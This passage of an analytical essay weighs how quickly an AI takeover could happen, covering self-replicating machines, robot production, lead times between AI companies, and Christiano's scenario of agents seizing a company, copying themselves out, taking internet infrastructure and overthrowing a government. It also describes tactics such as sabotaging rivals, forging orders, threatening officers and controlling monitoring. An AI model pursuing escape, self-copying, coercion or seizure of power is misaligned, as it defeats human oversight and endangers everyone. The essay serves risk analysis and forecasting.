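### From thinking to physical power

Cotra has proposed measuring takeoff by physical technology instead of intelligence. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, she supposes that from 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of researchers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how much progress these fields would make in each calendar year, measured in years of progress at the old human pace.

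People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first spend some months improving its own software, while the physical world changed little. It would then need only "months or weeks or days" to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. Those who expect a slower takeoff think the same change would take years, because AI would first have to automate chip factories and the rest of its supply chain. Many sceptics expect research to speed up modestly at most. Cotra notes that if the fast view is right, a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons.

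No past society had researchers like these, so history can't settle the question. It does suggest that learning how to make something can take less time than producing the materials. In 1946 the United States knew how to build an atomic bomb but was short of enriched uranium and plutonium.

As Kokotajlo suggested, an AI could avoid much of this delay by using machines and people already in place. But enough useful machines would have to be connected and vulnerable. Hired people also work at human speed, and some would ask questions.

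### Self-replicating machinery

The proposed escape from slow production is machinery that can build more of itself. K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which imagines microscopic machines that assemble products molecule by molecule. If one machine can make another, two can make four, and the AI can start with almost nothing. The time needed is

t = d × log₂(M/m)

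Here d is the time the machines take to double, m is their starting mass and M is the mass the AI needs. Starting with a gram, the results vary enormously:

| Doubling time | Time to reach a tonne | Time to reach a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 7 hours | 13 hours |
| 1 day | 20 days | 40 days |
| 1 month | 1 year 8 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 1 year | 20 years | 40 years |

Some bacteria double every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, so growth at the fastest rate in the table is physically possible for a while, but bacteria soon run out of food. If machines contained as much chemical energy per tonne as dry wood, doubling their mass to a million tonnes in 20 minutes would take about 8 trillion watts, roughly two-fifths of the rate at which humanity uses energy. An AI might need far less material to attack its opponents than to replace their industry, so machines of this kind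 would speed up destruction more than they would speed up governing.

The table also assumes that the first machine already works. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines were impossible because their tools would be too bulky and sticky to put individual atoms in place. Drexler replied that living cells already contain molecular machines that build things. Cells show that self-replication works, but nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials and also make whatever its designer wants, including computer chips.

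Yudkowsky's one-week estimate has since been partly tested. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. No microscopic factories followed in the next six years. This does not refute him, because he assumed an AI that could do all the other steps too, but those steps are evidently a large part of the work. AlphaFold was also trained on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over half a century. An AI that needed data nobody had collected would first have to run experiments to get it.

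Proponents expect a superintelligence to learn more from each experiment and simulate many others, which could save a great deal of time. But a week-long plan allows at most seven rounds of a day-long experiment, and each failed design uses up a round. Self-replicating machinery could make a takeover in days possible if the AI got the design nearly right on the first attempt, or had already finished developing it in secret. In the second case, the development time counts as part of the preparation phase.

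### Doing without human labour

A self-sufficient AI could maintain and expand its own hardware, power and supplies without people. Cotra's test is whether the AI population could keep growing if every human died. AIs would have to run power stations, repair machines, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen.

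Lee's main evidence is how slowly working robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They seemed to work well and needed no major breakthrough, but they are still not everywhere. Waymo's driverless cars have also taken years to expand. Humanoid robots are much harder to perfect, partly because human hands can feel and adjust their grip so precisely. They must also be cheap to repair, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week is little use. Lee expects it to take another ten to twenty years after someone builds a good prototype to make 100 million or a billion robots.

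Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful, and companies already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. She suggests extrapolating from production once everyone agrees that the robots are good enough. If companies made 10,000 such robots in the first year and doubled production annually, their total output would pass a million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which this growth would supply within the ten years she forecasts. Supplying 100 million would take longer.

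They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people never write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Like the explorers at Cooper Creek, they could have the ingredients but not know an essential step. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on many of these skills by then because automating them is profitable. A sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

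AI is far from self-sufficient today. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population, and Lee agrees. She thinks the number of people AI needs matters more than the date it becomes completely independent, because once it needed only a few thousand, it might be able to coerce them or find volunteers. Lee doubts that so few would ever be enough, because a mine in Chile, for example, may need someone on site for the 1% of the work that a robot can't do. He thinks an AI could direct a whole society through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace its workers, but he hopes people would refuse to take part.

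Cotra also takes seriously the chance that an AI would skip humanoid robots and direct laboratory research into small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks it is hard to show that this is very unlikely. Lee suspects such a different technology would take decades to develop.

*If Anyone Builds It* also argues that an AI would not have to build a supply chain from nothing, because it could use human computers, robots and laboratories until it had something better. This is a good reason to think that dependence on people would not stop a takeover, but it also implies that the takeover would take longer. The AI would have to leave much of human society working for as long as it needed human factories, giving people time to discover what was happening and resist.

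### Destroying, disabling and governing

How much labour an AI needs depends on what it does to its opponents. Killing people could be quickest if the weapons were already in place, but in late 2026 it would also kill the workers who keep the AI running. Without them, power stations would start to fail within days or weeks. Some people imagine a few solar-powered robots surviving on salvaged chips and slowly rebuilding. With no humans left to oppose it, even an AI that rebuilt very slowly would eventually control the world.

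That outcome requires killing almost everyone. If 1% of humanity survived, the AI would face more than 80 million people with strong reason to destroy its robots, and it would have to fight them while its equipment wore out. An AI that did not care about its own survival could ignore this problem, but it would then have destroyed humanity without gaining control of anything. The American nuclear monopoly had a milder version of the same weakness, since the United States could destroy Soviet cities with bombs but could not use bombs to govern them.

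Disabling opponents would keep more of the workforce alive. An AI might disrupt communications, freeze bank accounts or stop armies from receiving orders. It could do some of this within minutes, but the effects may not last. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within about six hours by switching the equipment back on by hand at the substations. A more capable attacker could do much more damage, but it would have to keep people from repairing it or finish the takeover before they did.

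Governing takes the most cooperation. Tens of millions of people would have to keep running mines, farms and power stations, and officials would have to pass on the AI's orders. The East India Company never had enough Europeans to rule India alone, and it spent decades building an army and a tax system that Indians would work for. People might also wait to see who was winning, as Cortés's potential allies did.

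An AI could govern within hours only if the obedience it needed already existed, as it does for the winners of a coup. That would be possible in a country where AI systems already ran the ministries, factories and much of the army. The final seizure might then be almost instant, because people would have spent years putting those systems in place.

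## AI takeover over months or years

A slow takeover can still succeed. The East India Company took sixty-one years after Plassey to defeat its last serious rivals, but still came to rule India. People would have more chances to notice and stop an AI that needed three years instead of three days, but they might not use them. Over months or years, the outcome depends largely on whether one AI, or the company that owns it, can build a large enough lead and keep it long enough to turn it into control.

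### Lead time and takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares how far ahead the leading project is with how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly complete it before any other project begins its own. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

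To see how long leads usually last, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered important:

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
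| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Their lengths depend on what counts as catching up. Bostrom's gap of 36 months for the hydrogen bomb ends with the Soviet Union's 1955 test of a bomb that got most of its power from fusion. But the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb.

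Bostrom suggests that mathematical ideas may be a closer comparison with AI, because they need no new factories. Public-key cryptography, for example, lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Academics discovered its main methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s and kept them secret. A secret lead can therefore last for years, although the academics caught up without knowing they were behind.

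A project can gain a large lead over a competitor even if their takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, a project takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and starts six months ahead of its nearest competitor. It takes nine months to reach crossover, where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. By then, its competitor is still three months short of crossover.

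One of Grace's readers asked why a competitor with good enough surveillance couldn't run the leader's code. Another replied that the competitor might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might not suit its computers. These delays could matter if takeoff lasted months, but probably not if it lasted several years.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, as Ajeya Cotra notes in a post on Planned Obsolescence. The value of such a lead depends on how fast research is moving:

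lead in progress = lead in calendar time × speed of research

Here a speed of 1 means the ordinary pace of human researchers. If the leader and its competitor both speed up and stay three months apart, the gap in what their systems can do still grows:

| Speed of research | Progress in a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months |
| 4 to 5 | 12 to 15 months |
| 10 | 2½ years |
| 40 | 10 years |

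The second row uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He thinks that once AI does all AI research, four to five years of progress could happen in one year, according to a summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026).

Even in the last row, the competitor reaches the leader's present position three months later. The leader might have designs that would have taken people ten more years to produce, but it would have only three months to build anything from them. It would therefore do best to use its lead on things that need little construction, such as hacking, persuasion or sabotaging its competitor's research. If the sabotage worked, the lead could grow well beyond three months.

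In the 2014 discussion of Grace's summary, Paul Christiano described how a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if the ability to do AI research became far more valuable overnight. He thought this fairly unlikely, because the change would have to surprise most of the world. If investors and governments saw it coming, they would put their own money into AI research first.

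### Kokotajlo's case for a gradual takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a gradual takeoff doesn't rule out a single project becoming dominant, though many people who expect a gradual takeoff conclude that it does. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run ten to a hundred times faster, and still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

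He starts from the claim that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. He thought the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the world of 1910. If progress ran ten times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a thirty-year lead was then, and if it ran a hundred times faster, so would a lead of about four months.

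One reader objected that the German army of 1939, if sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because it depended on supplies that the world did not yet produce. The reader also pointed to Afghanistan, where American forces in 2001 faced fighters whose heavy weapons mostly dated from the 1980s or earlier. That technological lead of decades was enough for the United States to overthrow the Taliban government within months, but not to secure lasting control, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

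Kokotajlo also used a simple model to show that a project could pull ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. Each project can use all published discoveries as well as its own secret ones. With invented numbers, the model works like this:

| | Discoveries made each year | Discoveries available each year |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, which publishes nothing | 12 | 112 |
| Closest competitor, which publishes nothing | 10 | 110 |
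| Everyone else, who publish everything | 100 | 100 |

The leader stays in front even though it makes only a tenth of the discoveries. After five years it is about seven months ahead of everyone who publishes, but only about one month ahead of its closest competitor. Kokotajlo noted that the gaps would grow faster if each discovery helped a project make further discoveries. Even so, secrecy alone would not give the leader a long lead over a competitor of nearly the same size.

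He imagined a leader that started a year ahead and saw its lead shrink to six months. He wrote that those six months would equal 15 to 150 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace, but at the speeds he assumed, the correct range is 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would pass his thirty-year test only if progress were at least sixty times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution.

### Spies, sales and rival coalitions

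Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still finished its own bomb four years later. But the Soviet Union also had to make its own plutonium, whereas someone who steals a trained AI model can use it right away if they have enough computers to run it.

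Theft looks like a serious threat to any lead today. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports Christiano saying in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently had "extremely unsophisticated actors" inside their systems, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Christiano thought fixing the problem would take months, possibly six to twelve.

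Poor security makes it less likely that one company will dominate, but it doesn't make people safer from AI. If the leading companies slowed down because their systems had become dangerous, a country that had stolen their methods could carry on. Christiano therefore wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft.

A company that keeps its technology to itself also gives up the revenue from selling it. Kokotajlo replied that investors and parent companies often support unprofitable AI companies for years. Christiano answered that in such a fast-growing economy, companies that sold their technology would soon have far more money for computers than one that didn't. A company can partly avoid this trade-off by selling access to a model without revealing how it works, as most leading AI companies now do. A government could avoid it completely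 by taxing everyone else to fund a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead this way and become able to win a war easily, so the two disagreed mainly about companies.

Competitors could also join forces. If everyone else in the invented example stopped publishing and pooled their work with the closest competitor, they would have 110 discoveries a year and the leader only 12. Kokotajlo thought this would be hard to organise, because AI research depended on a few exceptional people talking face to face. Christiano thought AI research depended more on computers, energy and data, which many companies supply. The cost of training today's models supports Christiano's view. But the alliance would have to keep its secrets from the leader, and Kokotajlo seems right that this would be much harder for a large alliance than for a single company.

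### Armed forces that depend on one company

In her Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra describes how governments could give the leading company the physical power it lacked. She compares AI to the cars police need to catch criminals who have cars. People will need AI to find flaws in software before attackers do, to detect fraud and to stop hostile drones. Every country's armed forces could eventually depend on AI to defend them against other countries' AI.

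If AI then began to speed up AI research, a company with a lead of a few months might soon have systems that no competitor's AI could check, and people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company had secretly trained its AI to obey its chief executive, it could control a government through the systems it had sold to that government. It could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons.

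The danger would exist even if every executive were loyal. Companies are likely to use broadly similar methods to train the AI systems that run the American and Chinese armed forces. Cotra thinks that if both sets of systems had aims their makers never intended, they might cooperate against both governments, even if the two sets had different aims.

She suggests two laws. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally, and the other would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Independent inspectors would check compliance with both.

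Requiring companies to sell their AI to others would make it harder for one company to gain exclusive access to powerful AI, but it would also spread any hidden fault in a model to more places. Keeping several companies equally capable also has a drawback, because, as Cotra points out, a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its systems safe.

### Christiano's dates and scenario

Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave his November forecasts as a private citizen. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviewed him about the coming year, and Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported on his lectures in Toronto a week earlier:

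| Event | Period | Chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Next year | Closer to 10% than 1% | None stated |
| AI takeover | Next year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers take no precautions that slow them much |
| Superintelligence | Next year | About a third | Developers don't slow down |
| AI takeover | Next three years | "Something like a coin flip" | Development continues as fast as possible |

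These figures estimate when something might happen, not how long it would take. A 10% chance of takeover within a year covers both an attack that lasts an afternoon and a struggle that lasts ten months. The 10% and one-third figures also rest on different assumptions about whether developers slow down, so dividing the first by the second does not show that superintelligence has a 30% chance of taking over.

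Christiano did describe a sequence of events. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, outlines it as follows:

1. AI research speeds up sharply inside one of the leading companies.
2. A group of AI agents gains effective control of the company.
3. The agents copy themselves to computers outside it.
4. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet.
5. They overthrow the American government.

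All this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months. Häggström's outline doesn't include a length for each step, but the takeover would have to take less than the whole period, because the AI must first become capable enough. Losing control of the company would probably be part of the preparation, and overthrowing the government would be the seizure of power.

The scenario also avoids Christiano's own 2014 objection that a small team would need an enormous productivity gain to outcompete the world. These agents would not have to outproduce anyone at first, because they would take over computers and networks that others had built. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that Christiano might have outlined much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

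Other forecasters disagree about the date. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosive improvement in AI will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. People who disagree about when such systems will arrive could still agree about how long a takeover would last.

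### Weapons that need people

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that overthrowing a government would be much harder for an AI than the earlier steps of a takeover, and that the AI would have to seize existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armed forces not to fight. Many other writers treat the overthrow as the natural next step once AI controls enough computers.

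Steckler once commanded an American military company with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The United States has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Soldiers guard and operate most military equipment, which generally has no internet connection. Even the drones the armed forces call "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots, and people have to switch them on or launch them.

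He doesn't expect this to change quickly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019. He concedes that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but doubts it would overcome them all.

This is good evidence that an AI could not take over the American arsenal in an afternoon in late 2026, but weaker evidence about what would happen over several months. A helicopter with no internet connection still needs fuel, spare parts and orders, and armies increasingly rely on computer networks to deliver them. Kitchener's soldiers also had weapons that nobody could disable from a distance, but they could not have fought at Omdurman without supplies.

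Steckler's examples of slow replacement come mostly from peacetime or from a military service that saw no urgent need to change. Ukraine went from making a few thousand drones in 2022 to more than a million in 2024, because it was fighting for survival. Most of those drones still needed human pilots, which supports his point about operators, but the increase shows that an army can change its equipment within two years.

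An AI would not need to control weapons if it could persuade the people who control them, as coup plotters do. It might try to forge orders, threaten officers or help one political faction against another. These attempts could fail, as the Soviet coup did, but they would not require the army's equipment to be replaced first.

Replacing equipment accounts for only part of the delay. Steckler also argues that competing cultural, financial, political and bureaucratic interests make it hard to change an organisation as large as the American armed forces.

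If other institutions are as hard to change, the dependence Cotra describes could take years to develop, because governments and companies would have to retrain staff, rewrite rules and learn to trust new systems. But an AI that broke into a network would not have to wait for the network's owner to reorganise, and organisations that are slow to change would also be slow to defend themselves.

### How fast robot production could grow

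An AI that could not seize enough weapons might build its own, but it would need robots or people willing to work for it. Kokotajlo has suggested that car factories could be converted to make robots, as governments converted civilian factories during the Second World War. The robots could then help build more factories. In Rodriguez's summary of Kokotajlo's proposal, a superintelligence might begin by using phones to coach unskilled workers through construction tasks.

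American aircraft production in the Second World War gives a rough idea of how fast industry can expand. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Production roughly tripled in the fastest year and grew sixteenfold over the four years, an average of one doubling a year. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 but did not reach its target of one bomber an hour there until 1944.

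Suppose again that companies make 10,000 capable humanoid robots in the first year. If production grew faster than by doubling every year, their total output would pass a million and 100 million much sooner:

| Yearly growth in production | Total passes 1 million | Total passes 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 7th year | 14th year |
| Triples | 5th year | 10th year |
| Grows tenfold | 3rd year | 5th year |

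The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year. If a tenth of that capacity made one robot in place of each vehicle, it would produce 9 million robots a year. Reaching that rate within three years of the first 10,000 robots would require output to grow almost tenfold each year. Materials would probably not be the limit, because a humanoid robot weighs perhaps a twentieth as much as a car. Small motors, precise gears and working hands would be harder to supply, since car factories don't make them in anything like the numbers needed.

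It seems possible that an industry with a good design and wartime urgency could be making millions of robots a year within three to five years. AI might shorten this by planning factories better and finding simpler designs, but it would still have to install the machinery. The three to five years would begin only once a company had built a good enough humanoid robot, which none has yet done.

### Slow preparation and a quick seizure

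People would probably build most of this industry themselves, for ordinary reasons. Suppose a country spends six years replacing vehicle crews with AI, automating its ports and power stations, and letting AI systems handle military supplies. On one day in the seventh year, the systems stop obeying the government. The takeover takes a day if we count only the seizure, but it would have been impossible in the first year.

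The country might also have lost control before that day. Kokotajlo dated the loss of control in Peru to the point when the Incas no longer had a realistic chance of driving the Spaniards out. By that test, the imaginary country could have lost control in the fourth year, when it retired the last crews who knew how to fight without AI, three years before anything visibly went wrong.

Preparation on this scale would be easy to see, but it would be hard to tell whether it was for a takeover, because loyal and disloyal AI systems would need the same contracts, factories and exercises. Similarly, Portugal's rulers knew in 1974 how many tanks they had, but they could not tell which crews would fire on the rebels.

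The amount of warning therefore depends on the kind of takeover. The times below are rough judgements, not forecasts:

| Kind of takeover | What people might notice | Warning before the seizure | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack within hours, with a secretly made weapon | Odd purchases, deliveries or use of computers | None to a few months | The AI needs few materials |
| One company pulls far ahead | It stops releasing its best models | Months | Only its staff see how capable they are |
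| Agents escape from their company, as in Christiano's scenario | Agents break rules or copy themselves | Days to months | The agents may control the monitoring |
| AI builds its own industry and weapons | New mines, factories and power stations | Years | It looks like economic growth |
| Armed forces come to depend on AI | Budgets, contracts and retiring crews | Years | Tests may not reveal hidden aims |

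Bostrom expected governments to start watching AI projects closely, and perhaps to nationalise them, once respected scientists believed that superintelligence was near. He also warned that intelligence agencies might miss the signs or politicians might ignore them. An OpenAI Foundation board member has now publicly warned of takeover within a year, so governments can no longer claim that they weren't warned. They could still disagree about whether a particular incident was serious enough to justify shutting anything down.

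Waiting for clearer evidence would also make it harder to act. A government that became suspicious in the second year of the imaginary build-up could cancel a few contracts. If it became suspicious only in the sixth year, it would have to take much of its army out of service, perhaps while a rival country kept its own AI systems running.
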